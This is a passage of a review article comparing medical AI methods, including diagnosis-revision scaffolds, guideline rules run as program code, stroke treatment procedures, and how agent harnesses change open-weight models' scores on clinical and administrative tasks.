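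The system then makes limited corrections. It can remove a diagnosis only if there is explicit evidence against it, and it can add an overlooked diagnosis or a missing test. The model continues with the corrected list, so choosing better tests early gives it better evidence later.

Cao and Chen tested this on 188 difficult respiratory cases, each revealed in three stages. A language model graded the results from 0 to 1.

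| Model | Revising the diagnosis | Planning tests | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.24 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.35 → 0.68 | 0.32 → 0.65 | 0.59 → 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.28 → 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.70 |

The improvement in planning tests is partly expected, because the profiles supply the required tests that the grader checks for. The gain of 10 to 12 points in the final diagnosis is better evidence that the procedure helps. When Cao and Chen removed the profiles and kept the rest of the procedure, GPT-5.5's final-diagnosis score fell to 0.62, almost its baseline. Most of the benefit came from the medical knowledge in the profiles, and asking the model to check its work added little.

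This is encouraging for small open-weight models, whose main weakness in EviDx was missing knowledge, but Cao and Chen didn't test any open-weight model with VeriDx. They did test several without it, and the results show that the gap with proprietary models can depend on the quality of the intermediate steps. When the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and the proprietary GPT-5.5 each worked through the stages alone, their intermediate steps were poor and both scored 0.30 for accuracy. When specialists supplied the lists of possible diagnoses and the test plans for the earlier stages, Kimi scored 0.80 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88.

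Surprisingly, Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model from 2024, had the highest unaided accuracy in the same comparison, at 0.56. Its recall (the share of correct items it found) was 0.62, close to GPT-5.5's 0.64, so it probably scored higher by adding fewer wrong suggestions. Cao and Chen note that models often expand their lists too much. A small model with short answers can therefore look better than a frontier model on a measure that penalises extra suggestions.

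## Guidelines carried out by program rules

In the VeriDx experiments, most of the benefit came from written medical knowledge, and asking a model to check its own work added little. Clinical guidelines are an especially usable form of this knowledge because many of their recommendations are already rules, such as giving a certain drug if the cancer has spread and carries a certain mutation. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned such rules into program code and used the language model only to read the patient's record and write the answer. They tested their system, MedDEx, on open-weight models with just 7 or 8 billion parameters.

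### Earlier ways to automate a guideline

The idea of running guidelines as program rules is older than language models. Lu and colleagues trace it to Arden Syntax and PROforma, two languages for writing clinical rules that a computer can run, which researchers described in 1994 and 2003. These programs need structured data, so they can act on a potassium level stored as a number but not on a sentence in a discharge letter. People also had to write the rules by hand, and guidelines contain many phrases, such as "not improving", that are hard to express as code.

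*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to turn the guideline into a tree of yes-or-no questions, which the researchers check by hand. Another model answers the questions for a particular patient ("Does the patient have a thunderclap headache?"), and a program follows the branch for each answer. If a diagnosis requires two of three listed features, the model answers a separate question about each and the program counts the answers.

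They tested this with GPT-4o on 323 invented case notes about headache, lower back pain and prostate cancer. It referred every patient who needed a referral, but only 35 of the cases didn't need one. Thirty of those were headache cases, and GPT-4o wrongly referred 21 or 22 of them, judging by its reported precision of 0.82 for headache. Referring every headache patient would have given a precision of 0.77.

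Choosing the right pathway was harder. The F1 score, which falls when a system misses cases or assigns them wrongly, was 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and 0.44 for headache. The prostate guideline relies on laboratory values, whereas the headache guideline relies on phrases such as "denies neurological deficits", which GPT-4o often handled badly. Deng and colleagues did not test real notes because giving GPT-4o access to patient records was too great a privacy risk.

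### How MedDEx divides the work

CPGPrompt asks the model one question at each branch. MedDEx asks for all the relevant facts before any rule runs, and code then works out whatever follows from them, such as the stage of a tumour. The process has three stages, which these formulas describe:

Reading: (ŝ, e) = M(read, x, P)

Applying the guideline: s = ŝ ∪ F(e), then O = R(s)

Writing: y = M(write, x, s, G_O)

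M is the language model, x is the patient's record, and P is the list of conditions in the guideline. For each condition, the model picks a value from a fixed set, much like filling in the radiology protocol form, and these values make up ŝ. The model also extracts raw evidence, e, such as tumour size and the affected lymph nodes.

The functions F calculate further conditions from this evidence. Adding them to ŝ gives the patient state, s. The rule executor, R, starts at the top of the guideline's decision graph and follows the branches that match s until it reaches an end point. O is the set of decisions the guideline allows there, and G_O is the guideline text that goes with them. The model then writes the answer, y, using that text instead of the whole guideline. If O contains several options, the model chooses among them.

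Two proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, drafted the code. The researchers then checked it against the guidelines, tested it on examples and froze it before the evaluation. This arrangement could suit a hospital with a closed network. Guidelines contain no patient data, so proprietary models can help write the rules outside the hospital, and an open-weight model can use those rules inside it.

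### One patient from record to plan

Doctors describe the stage of a lung cancer with the letters T for the size and extent of the tumour, N for spread to lymph nodes, and M for distant spread (M0 means none and M1 means some). MedDEx's lung cancer rules use the stage and a few other facts to choose one of nine scenarios from American and Chinese guidelines. Several rules include a driver mutation, which is a genetic change that fuels the tumour's growth and that a drug may be able to target. The program checks the rules in this order and stops at the first match.

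| Order | Condition | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1, driver mutation, disease progressed after treatment | Advanced with driver mutation, later treatment |
| 2 | M1, driver mutation | Advanced with driver mutation, first treatment |
| 3 | M1, limited spread (at most five lesions), first treatment | Limited spread |
| 4 | M1, disease progressed after treatment | Advanced without driver mutation, later treatment |
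| 5 | Any other M1 | Advanced without driver mutation, first treatment |
| 6 | M0, curative surgery done | Treatment after surgery |
| 7 | M0, N3 | Locally advanced, inoperable |
| 8 | M0, with N2, T3 or T4 | Possibly operable |
| 9 | Any other M0 | Operable |

In one of the paper's examples, a patient has had a 1.8 cm lung tumour removed. One of two hilar lymph nodes, which lie where the airways enter the lung, contained cancer, and the tumour had a driver mutation, EGFR L858R. The model extracts these facts from the record. The stage calculator applies the standard staging rules and returns T1b for the tumour's size, N1 for the hilar node and M0 because there is no distant spread.

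M0 rules out the first five scenarios. The surgery is complete, so the program stops at the sixth, which covers treatment after surgery. The model reads the guideline text for that scenario and recommends osimertinib, a drug that targets the mutation, for at least three years. The patient's doctor had recorded the same stage and chosen the same treatment.

If the model had wrongly recorded that the patient had not had surgery, every rule would still work correctly, but the program would skip the sixth scenario, find no N3, N2, T3 or T4, and stop at the ninth, operable. The model would then get guideline text for a patient whose tumour is still in place, so its plan could well begin with an operation to remove a tumour that is no longer there. The model still has the full record when it writes the answer and might detect the contradiction, but its task is to stay within the scenario that the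 rules selected.

Mistaking a benign finding for a metastasis could be a worse error. *CoMMa* (2026) includes an excerpt from a lung cancer record that mentions a "T4 bone island, favored benign", a probably harmless spot in the fourth thoracic vertebra. The stage calculator ignores findings that the record describes as benign or uncertain. If the model extracted the spot without the word "benign", the calculator could count it as distant spread, and the program would then choose a scenario for metastatic disease. A small model might also confuse the vertebra T4 with the tumour category T4.

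Some mistakes don't change the patient's scenario. If the model had missed the cancerous hilar node in the first patient, the stage would have been wrong (N0 instead of N1), but the scenario would have been the same because the sixth rule doesn't depend on lymph nodes. This helps explain why, when the researchers removed the stage calculator and let the model do the staging, exact staging accuracy fell by 18.8 points but agreement with doctors' treatment plans fell by only 1.3.

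Missing facts are another risk. The model can record a mutation status as unknown, but the order of the rules would then place a patient with M1 disease among patients without a driver mutation, unless the spread was limited. The writing step can report that the status is unknown. Lu and colleagues did not test a version that stops and requests the missing result.

### Large gains on one benchmark and small ones on another

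The first two tests use invented patients. *MedGUIDE* (2025) turned decision trees from US cancer guidelines into multiple-choice questions, and Lu and colleagues used 7,747 of the questions. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MEGA-CDP, in which a model receives a guideline and a patient case and must give each step of the decision as well as the conclusion. Its test set has 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines.

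Lu and colleagues compared MedDEx with a single prompt and several more elaborate methods. In MedAgents, copies of the model play specialists who discuss the case. In MDAgents, a moderator first decides whether the case needs such a discussion. MA-RAG looks up more evidence when the model's candidate answers differ. The table shows scores out of 100, and the last column gives the average number of model calls per MEGA-CDP case with Qwen3-8B.

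| Method | Qwen3-8B, MedGUIDE | Qwen3-8B, MEGA-CDP | Llama-3.1-8B, MedGUIDE | Llama-3.1-8B, MEGA-CDP | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 68.8 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 74.3 | 1.0 |
| MedAgents | 69.4 | 77.2 | 56.1 | 67.3 | 20.5 |
| MDAgents | 66.0 | 78.6 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 17.1 |
| MA-RAG | 69.3 | 83.7 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 5.9 |
| MedDEx | 69.7 | 96.3 | 69.3 | 92.2 | 2.3 |

The rules raised agreement with the correct conclusion by 13 points for Qwen and 18 for Llama on MEGA-CDP, compared with 0.9 and 2.6 points on MedGUIDE. Lu and colleagues explain that several MedGUIDE options may remain after the rules have run, so the model still has to choose among them.

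The simulated discussions were slow and mostly unhelpful. MedAgents and MDAgents did worse than a single prompt on MEGA-CDP with both models, and with Llama they also lost 11 and 16 points on MedGUIDE. Similarly, the simulated panel of doctors in MAI-DxO made most models do worse in the GraphDx tests. On MedGUIDE, MedAgents made ten times as many calls per case as MedDEx and took 152 seconds, compared with 1.1 for MedDEx.

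### Rules built from the answer key

MedDEx's rules and MEGA-CDP's correct answers come from the same trees, so its score of 96.3% doesn't mean it follows real guidelines that often. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 turn each guideline into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. Each path through the tree became a correct answer, and GPT-5.2 then wrote a patient description that settles every condition on that path. Lu and colleagues compiled MedDEx's rules from the published trees. MedDEx therefore only has to recover the yes-or-no answers from a description written to contain them, and the program can then retrace the path. Lu and colleagues built the MedGUIDE rules in the same way, from that benchmark's own trees.

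The comparison between methods is still useful because the researchers didn't use the test answers to write the rules, and they gave every method the same guideline knowledge. The results therefore support the claim that code follows a known decision tree more reliably than a small model does. But if GPT-5.2 misread a guideline, the rules would contain the same mistake and the benchmark would mark it as correct. Chen and colleagues checked material from 500 guidelines and found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the paths and 1% of the patient descriptions.

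The benchmarks also leave out some of the material that is hardest to write as program rules. *MedGUIDE* excluded trees with loops or ambiguous end points, and Chen and colleagues excluded guidelines that consist mainly of flowcharts.

Turning guidelines into code can introduce mistakes. For *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated 2,793 small programs from guidelines and later examined one about collecting urine samples from children. The guideline calls for a catheter if a reliable clean-catch sample isn't possible, but the program could recommend both methods at once. It had passed the automatic checks, which tested whether it ran and matched a decision tree written by a model. A doctor who compared the program with the guideline could have caught the error. For MedDEx, the researchers reviewed the code themselves and state that this was not independent clinical validation.

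### Real lung cancer records

The third test, LungCURE, avoids this circularity. It contains about 1,000 real lung cancer cases in Chinese and English, and the reference is the plan that the patient's own doctor wrote. Lu and colleagues built the rules for it from the published guidelines. The table gives the results for the English records when each model worked from the record alone. Plan agreement is a score out of 100 that a language model gives for how closely the plan matches the doctor's.

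| Model | Exact stage, single prompt (%) | Exact stage, MedDEx (%) | Plan agreement, single prompt | Plan agreement, MedDEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.2 | 26.9 | 45.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.4 | 31.9 | 49.6 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 | 23.1 | 43.1 | 54.7 |

MedDEx beat the single prompt in every comparison, but its accuracy on the exact stage never exceeded 32%. With Qwen2.5-7B, it got T right in 52.5% of cases, N in 70.8% and M in 67.4%. Multiplying these gives 25%, close to the measured 26.9% for the exact stage, so errors in the three parts were nearly independent, as they were for radiology protocols. The calculator always gives the same result for the same evidence, so most errors probably arose when the model extracted the evidence.

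The researchers also compared drug names without using a language model as the judge. About 65% of the drugs in MedDEx's plans were also in the doctor's plan, but MedDEx named only 50% of the drugs the doctor had chosen. The corresponding figures for a single prompt were 47% and 43%. The rules therefore reduced inappropriate suggestions more than omissions, although a drug the doctor didn't choose isn't always wrong.

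On the Chinese records with Qwen3-8B, LCAgent, an earlier system that also selects scenarios by rule, agreed more closely with doctors' plans than MedDEx did (57.4 against 53.9).

### Prompts and rules with the same facts

Lu and colleagues tested whether better prompting could replace the rule program. They gave a model and the program the same extracted facts and the correct stage, then compared the scenarios they chose with those implied by the doctors' plans. The program chose correctly 79.9% of the time. The model chose correctly 38.3% of the time with only the list of scenarios, and 59.5% with the guideline's entry rules added word for word. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 58.3%, and adding nine worked examples lowered it to 35.4%.

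Most of this advantage came from patients with metastatic cancer, for whom the program scored 86.8% and the best prompt scored 52.1%. For other patients, the scores were 73.5% and 69.4%. The metastatic rules depend heavily on order, since the program has to check for a driver mutation before it considers earlier treatment or the number of lesions. With step-by-step reasoning, the model put patients in the right broad group as often as the program did (94.2%), so its errors came mainly from choosing between similar scenarios.

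The 79.9% may understate or overstate how well the rules work. A simple keyword program derived the reference scenarios from the doctors' plans and may have misread some plans. Doctors also depart from guidelines for good reasons, such as a patient's frailty, and the rules then count as wrong.

The rules are much less useful without good input. Working from the record alone, Qwen2.5-7B with the full system matched the doctor's scenario in 67.0% of cases. Agreement fell to 65.3% when the researchers removed the stage calculator and to 54.5% when they also removed the separate staging step. It then fell to 24.7% when they replaced the fixed fields with a free-text patient summary, although the rules stayed the same. A hospital that wants to use such rules should therefore put much of its effort into getting a model to fill in the fields correctly.

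A full guideline also covers far more decisions than nine scenarios do. *CancerGUIDE* (2025) used a language model to turn the US guideline for the most common type of lung cancer into a tree with 3,302 nodes, but clinicians didn't verify the tree. MedDEx's code makes the first broad choice and leaves details such as the exact drugs to the model. Its rules work as intended only if someone has already chosen the right guideline, whereas *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* tests models on decisions from across cancer medicine.

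### Comparison with proprietary models

Lu and colleagues tested no proprietary models, so their results can't show how much of the gap the rules closed. Chen and colleagues did test some on MEGA-CDP. They measured the accuracy of the conclusion and a pathway cost, for which a program lines up the model's steps with the correct ones in order:

pathway cost = (1/K) × Σ (1 − C)

K is the number of matched pairs of steps, and C is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well each pair agrees. A cost of 0 is a perfect match. In a second test, the model had to ask the simulated patient yes-or-no questions instead of reading a full description. All figures are percentages.

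| Model | Type | Correct conclusion | Pathway cost | Correct conclusion when asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | proprietary | 75.4 | 32.4 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | 65.1 | 44.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | proprietary | 63.1 | 28.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | open-weight | 75.8 | 41.2 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | open-weight | 65.5 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 63.1 | 39.2 | 33.1 |
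| Qwen3-8B | open-weight | 60.9 | 47.9 | 26.7 |

The largest open-weight model reached the correct conclusion as often as Claude when it had the full description, but its steps matched the guideline less closely than Claude's. When it had to ask questions, it did much worse than Claude.

MedDEx's 96.3% and Claude's 75.4% come from different papers and aren't comparable, so we can't conclude from them that a small model with rules beats a frontier model. Qwen3-8B with a single prompt scored 60.9% in Chen's paper and 83.2% in Lu's, on the same 7,458 cases. This 22-point difference is larger than the 13 points Qwen gained from the rules. Lu and colleagues convert repeated ratings into a score from 0 to 100, which may give partial credit to partly correct conclusions, and they may also have presented the guidelines differently.

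A fair test would score Claude alone, Claude with the rules and Qwen3-8B with the rules in the same way. Both systems with the rules would make the same decision from the same facts, so the remaining gap between them would come mostly from how well each model reads the record and writes the plan. A frontier model would probably still have an advantage on long, messy records.

Chen's results support Lu's claim that more reasoning doesn't always help. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length before answering was no more accurate than the ordinary version (both 63.0%), and its pathway cost was higher (50.2 versus 34.3).

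### Teaching the rules to the model

Shen and colleagues instead trained guideline logic into the model itself. They had GPT-5.4 extract recommendations from 841 guidelines and turn them into decision trees, which a program converted into code. Running the code on invented patients produced about 5,000 questions with answers, and another 5,000 that asked how the recommendation would change if one fact about the patient changed. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers to these questions, then used reinforcement learning on the first 5,000, with a reward for each correct answer.

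The trained model, MedGuideX-9B, averaged 58.9% on four tests of diagnosis and medical knowledge, up from 53.3% before training. GPT-5, a proprietary model from 2025, averaged 65.3%, so training closed 46% of the gap. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have put the large models at a disadvantage by cutting off some of their reasoning. Kimi K2.6, a far larger model, scored slightly below the untrained 9B model.

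Access to the guidelines helped much less than training did. Letting the untrained model search the guidelines added 0.8 points to its score, while training it on their raw text lowered the score by 4.8 points. A version of CPGPrompt in which the 9B model built its own decision tree for each question lowered the score by 13.1 points. This task was harder than the one Deng and colleagues set, because they had checked their trees in advance.

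A further test used guidelines that MedGuideX-9B had not seen in training and included the relevant passage with each question. Shen and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write 100 cases and then change one fact in each so that the correct recommendation changed. The model got both versions right for 51 of the 100 cases, up from 35 before training. Correct code given the right facts would have got all of them right. A hospital can also update a rule in code when a guideline changes, whereas a trained model may need retraining. However, training can help with questions for which nobody has written rules.

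### A stroke procedure tested on real patients

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, tested a lighter procedure, in which no code applies the guideline, on patients with suspected stroke. One model call summarises the case. The model then follows four reasoning steps set out in a prompt based on guidelines and chooses one of four answers: a clot-dissolving drug (thrombolysis), removal of the clot through a catheter, standard medical treatment, or a condition other than a stroke caused by a blocked artery.

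The researchers tested six open-weight models on 144 published case reports and 1,776 past patients from two hospitals. The table gives the percentage of correct treatment recommendations on the pooled cases.

| Model | Alone | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.4 | 54.1 |
| Baichuan-M1-14B | 57.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 59.9 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
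| gpt-oss-120b | 72.4 | 82.5 |

The average gain was 11 points, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 18.9%. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the case summaries for every model, so a stronger model helped the weaker ones, but the summaries added only 0.6 points to treatment accuracy. The four reasoning steps added 6.3 points, and the fixed choice of answers added 3.8.

GPT-4o, the only proprietary model, ran only on the published case reports. Without the procedure, it got 94 of the 144 right and the best open-weight model got 93. With the procedure, GPT-4o and the best open-weight model each got 108 right. There was almost no gap for the procedure to close, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

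The procedure also lowered the share of cases with an invented statement from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an important omission from 38.5% to 24.5%. For DeepSeek-R1 with the procedure, the figures were 10.9% and 14.7%. Accuracy can hide the most dangerous mistakes because it counts all mistakes equally. For example, a clot-dissolving drug could kill a patient with bleeding in the brain, and the two hospital groups included 90 such patients.

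In a final experiment, twelve doctors decided on treatment for 161 new patients with or without advice from DeepSeek-R1. Their accuracy was 73.1% without the advice and 88.6% with it. Junior doctors who weren't stroke specialists improved most, from 60.0% to 84.6%. Yan and colleagues write that one doctor judged each case once, which would give 161 decisions. But their confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.27 to 3.60, is far too narrow for that and fits about 2,000 decisions, roughly what twelve doctors judging every case would produce. With 161 decisions, the interval would be about 1.2 to 6.7, so the true benefit could be small.

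The doctors also worked from written cases, and the researchers had excluded patients with incomplete information. In a real emergency, a doctor may not know when the symptoms began, and that time often determines whether thrombolysis is safe.

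## The same model under different agent software

A hospital can connect an open-weight model to general agent software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and describe each medical task in the instructions instead of building a separate procedure for it. This software serves as the harness. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) measured how much the choice of harness matters by running the same models in several harnesses.

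### Five models in five harnesses

The researchers took 107 tasks of four kinds from public benchmarks. The last column gives the best average score, out of 1, that any combination of model and harness reached.

| Tasks | Number | What the model has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 32 | Choose the right medical calculators for a patient, find the inputs in the record and compute the results | 0.16 |
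| Record search | 23 | Answer a question from the notes of 70 to 100 consultations | 0.86 |
| Data workflows | 28 | Find the clinical trials a patient can join, process records or locate a tumour on a slide | 0.10 |
| Browser tasks | 24 | Handle insurance denials, referrals and equipment orders on hospital and insurer websites | 0.47 |

The five open-weight models had between 26 and 120 billion parameters: Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 30B, Qwen3.6-35B, GLM-4.7-Flash and gpt-oss-120b. The harnesses were Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, Hermes and ZeroClaw. Each of the 25 combinations attempted every task three times, for a total of 8,025 runs.

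For each model, the server, the parameters and the one-hour time limit stayed the same in every harness. Each harness kept its own prompts, tool formats and stopping rules, because a hospital that installs the harness gets these with it.

### Splitting the variation in scores

Wang and colleagues treat each average score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation

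The model effect is a model's average across all harnesses minus the overall average, and the harness effect is calculated the same way for a harness across all models. The interaction is what remains of a pair's average after subtracting the overall average and both effects. It shows whether a harness suits one model better than another. To get the shares, the researchers squared each part, summed the squares over all runs and divided by the total.

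In an invented example, model A scores 0.6 in harness X and 0.5 in harness Y, while model B scores 0.2 in X and 0.3 in Y. The overall average is 0.4, and the model effects are +0.15 for A and −0.15 for B. Both harnesses average 0.4, so the harness effect is zero. Each score is still 0.05 above or below its model's average, and this difference is the interaction. Squaring the model effect and the interaction gives 0.0225 and 0.0025, so the model accounts for 90% of the variation and the interaction for 10%. A hospital using model A should still choose X, and one using model B should choose Y.

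The table gives the measured shares as percentages.

| Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Record search | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Data workflows | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 |
| Browser tasks | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Average | 57.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

The harness and interaction together account for about a quarter of the variation, but some of that is noise, because averaging three runs doesn't remove all run-to-run variation. In a design of this size, chance alone should add about 6 percentage points to the interaction's share and 1 or 2 to the harness's, which leaves about 17% for the two combined. In the data workflows, chance could explain nearly all of the interaction.

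The model's share also depends on which models are compared, because including a much weaker one makes the choice of model look more important. Among Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss-120b, switching the harness changed the record-search scores more than switching the model did. For example, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.36 in ZeroClaw and 0.80 in Claude Code. It completed 26% of the browser tasks in Claude Code and none in Codex, although OpenAI makes both Codex and gpt-oss-120b.

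No harness was best for every model. The leading harness had a statistically clear lead over the runner-up in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type, and in both it was Claude Code with gpt-oss-120b. A hospital would therefore have to test the harness with the model it plans to use.

### Low scores on calculation and trial screening

The clinical calculation score is the accuracy of choosing calculators multiplied by the share of correct results. For example, a model that scores 0.5 for its choice of calculators and gets a quarter of the results right would score 0.125. No combination averaged more than 0.16. Qwen was about twice as accurate at choosing calculators as at producing the right values.

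In nine of the data workflow tasks, the model has to list every trial a patient is eligible for. Patients were eligible for 4.8 trials on average, but Qwen listed an average of 13.6 to 33.7, depending on the harness. Even if the shortest lists included every eligible trial, about two-thirds of their suggestions would be wrong, and someone would have to check them all.

These scores are low partly because the researchers removed calculation tasks that were too easy for GPT-5.4-mini, a small proprietary model. The data workflows come from *HealthAgentBench* (2026), in which the best system, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, solved 57.3% of the full set. That set also contains other tasks, so the figure only roughly indicates what a frontier model could do here.

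### Delivering an answer and getting it right

A run can fail because the answer is wrong or because there is no answer. For each harness:

average score = share of runs with an answer × average score of those answers

The choice of harness mostly affected how often a model gave an answer. On clinical calculation, Qwen answered in 46% of runs in one harness and 100% in another. On the questions it answered in every harness, its average score ranged only from 0.10 to 0.16. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for all five models on calculation and record search, and the answer rate varied more than the score in nine of the ten cases.

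This makes sense because a harness decides when to stop, whether to retry a failed tool call and whether to remind the model to save its work, but doesn't supply medical knowledge. In ZeroClaw, 50 of Qwen's 96 calculation runs hit the one-hour limit. In other runs the model stated its answer in the final message but never wrote it to the required file, which happened with 14% of the answers on calculation and 17% on record search. The researchers gave credit for these answers, but a hospital system that reads only the file would miss them.

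When the researchers turned on ZeroClaw's reminder to save the answer, Qwen's record-search score rose from 0.42 to 0.51. A similar reminder in Hermes led gpt-oss-120b to save four more answers, all wrong. Reminders help only if the model has already found the answer. Some of the small models' gains from EviDx's scaffold may likewise have come from giving a usable answer at all.

The comparison probably understates the effect of the harness on correctness, because it includes only questions that the model answered in all five harnesses, and these may be the easier ones. Qwen answered 39 of the 96 calculation questions in all five. There were also exceptions on record search, where gpt-oss-120b's scores on the shared questions ranged from 0.56 to 0.85 across harnesses.

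### Switching off one mechanism at a time

Commercial harnesses differ in many ways at once, so the researchers built a simple one, MH-Lab, with three mechanisms they could switch off separately. The first row for each model gives its score with all three on, and the other rows give the change in score when one is off.

| Model | Version | Calculation | Record search | Data workflows | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
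| Qwen3.6-35B | all on | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| | no summaries | +0.01 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.39 |
| | no plan | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| | tools hidden | 0.00 | −0.14 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | all on | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| | no summaries | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.17 |
| | no plan | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| | tools hidden | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

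When a task's history gets too long for the model to process at once, the model summarizes the older steps and continues from the summary. Without these summaries, 67 of Qwen's 72 browser runs and 48 of gpt-oss-120b's 65 exceeded the length limit, and almost none succeeded. In the data workflows, scores barely changed without summaries because complete success was rare anyway, but Qwen found far fewer of the correct items (its recall fell by 0.29).

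Summaries matter less when a model has plenty of context available. They occurred in only 2% to 5% of runs in the commercial harnesses, so the researchers limited each request in MH-Lab to 65,536 tokens to trigger them more often. A hospital whose graphics cards can't hold a long history would face a similar limit.

The plan is a list of finished and remaining steps, much simpler than a panel of simulated doctors. The model writes it, and the software shows it to the model on every turn. gpt-oss-120b depended on the plan in the browser tasks. Without it, the model's typical run fell from 176.5 turns to 63 and its score fell by 0.18, to almost zero. It apparently stopped before the work was done. Qwen's browser score showed no clear change. On calculation, Qwen's runs without a valid output rose from 24 to 47 of 96, but its score hardly changed because few of its answers were right in either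 case.

Some agent software hides tools behind a search function to save space. The models usually found the right tool but then called it by name, while the software accepted only calls through a special command. This happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 calculation runs, and Qwen used three times as many tokens for the same score. Hermes also hides tools this way, and turning off its tool search raised Qwen's score on 12 browser tasks from 0.17 to 0.50. A hospital that tried Qwen only in Hermes could easily conclude that the model couldn't do the work.

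The largest effects in this experiment were on the 24 browser tasks, which are all administrative. Another nine tasks involve finding errors in records or converting their format, so 33 of the 107 tasks have little to do with clinical decisions. Record search is closer to clinical decisions, but the model only has to find a single fact for each question, such as an earlier dose.

### The same harness with proprietary models

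Claude Code and Codex come from proprietary developers, but Wang and colleagues ran only open-weight models in them, so their results can't show whether a better harness narrows the gap with frontier models. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) tested both kinds of model with and without a harness designed for healthcare. The harness tracks the steps of a task, checks that actions took effect and controls what the model is authorised to do.

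The table shows results on 100 tasks, such as ordering tests and writing notes, in a simulated patient record system. Each score is the estimated percentage chance of at least one success in three attempts, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

| Model | Type | Original software | Healthcare harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | proprietary | 38 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 | proprietary | 33 | 36 |
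| Qwen3.7-Max | proprietary | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | proprietary | 17 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | proprietary | 7 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open-weight | 19 | 22 |
| MiniMax-M3 | open-weight | 17 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | open-weight | 2 | 15 |

With the healthcare harness, DeepSeek closed 16% of the 19-point gap between it and GPT-5.5 in the original software. But GPT-5.5 improved more with the same harness, so the gap grew to 23 points, though with 100 tasks that change could easily be chance. Kimi gained the most, probably because it could barely work with the original software, where it completed only 32% of the intermediate steps.

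On a sample of 20 of these tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 68% of the intermediate steps in the original software and 32% in Claude Code, which is general agent software.

### Do weak models gain the most?

Weaker models have more room to improve, but procedures help them more only up to a point. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with written instructions (skills) that another model had drafted from earlier attempts. On a set of software repairs, the open-weight Qwen3-235B solved 20.7% without them and gained up to 19.3 percentage points with them. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 74.2% and gained 2.6 points, while the weaker Qwen3-32B started at 3.6% and gained 4.4.

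The weakest model often didn't use the help. On a different test, Qwen3-32B opened a skill in 25% of its runs and followed it in 14% of those, while Opus opened one in 96% and followed it in 76% of those. However, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small proprietary model, gained the most on that test. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also reports that, among open-weight models on software tasks, fuller harnesses help weaker models more, but the weakest may not be able to use them reliably.

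In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how the form of a procedure affects strong and weak models. The models acted as customer service agents who had to follow an organisation's rules and refuse requests that didn't meet them. In the simplest version, the prompt contained the full rules as ordinary text. In the program version, the prompt contained all the rules rewritten as a step-by-step program, which also explained how to check each condition. In the guided version, software showed the model only the current part of this program, and the model had to report its progress through a tool before it could see the next part.

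The table gives the percentage of 125 banking tasks that each model handled correctly.

| Model | Ordinary text | Whole program | Guided step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81.6 | 81.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2 | 86.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 68.8 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8 | 75.2 | 48.8 |

The whole program never did worse than ordinary text. Step-by-step guidance helped DeepSeek but lowered the two weakest models' scores by 14 and 26 points. Its effect depended on the model's ability rather than on whether its weights were public, since DeepSeek is open-weight and GPT-4o mini is proprietary. Yu and colleagues reject the idea that more scaffolding is better.

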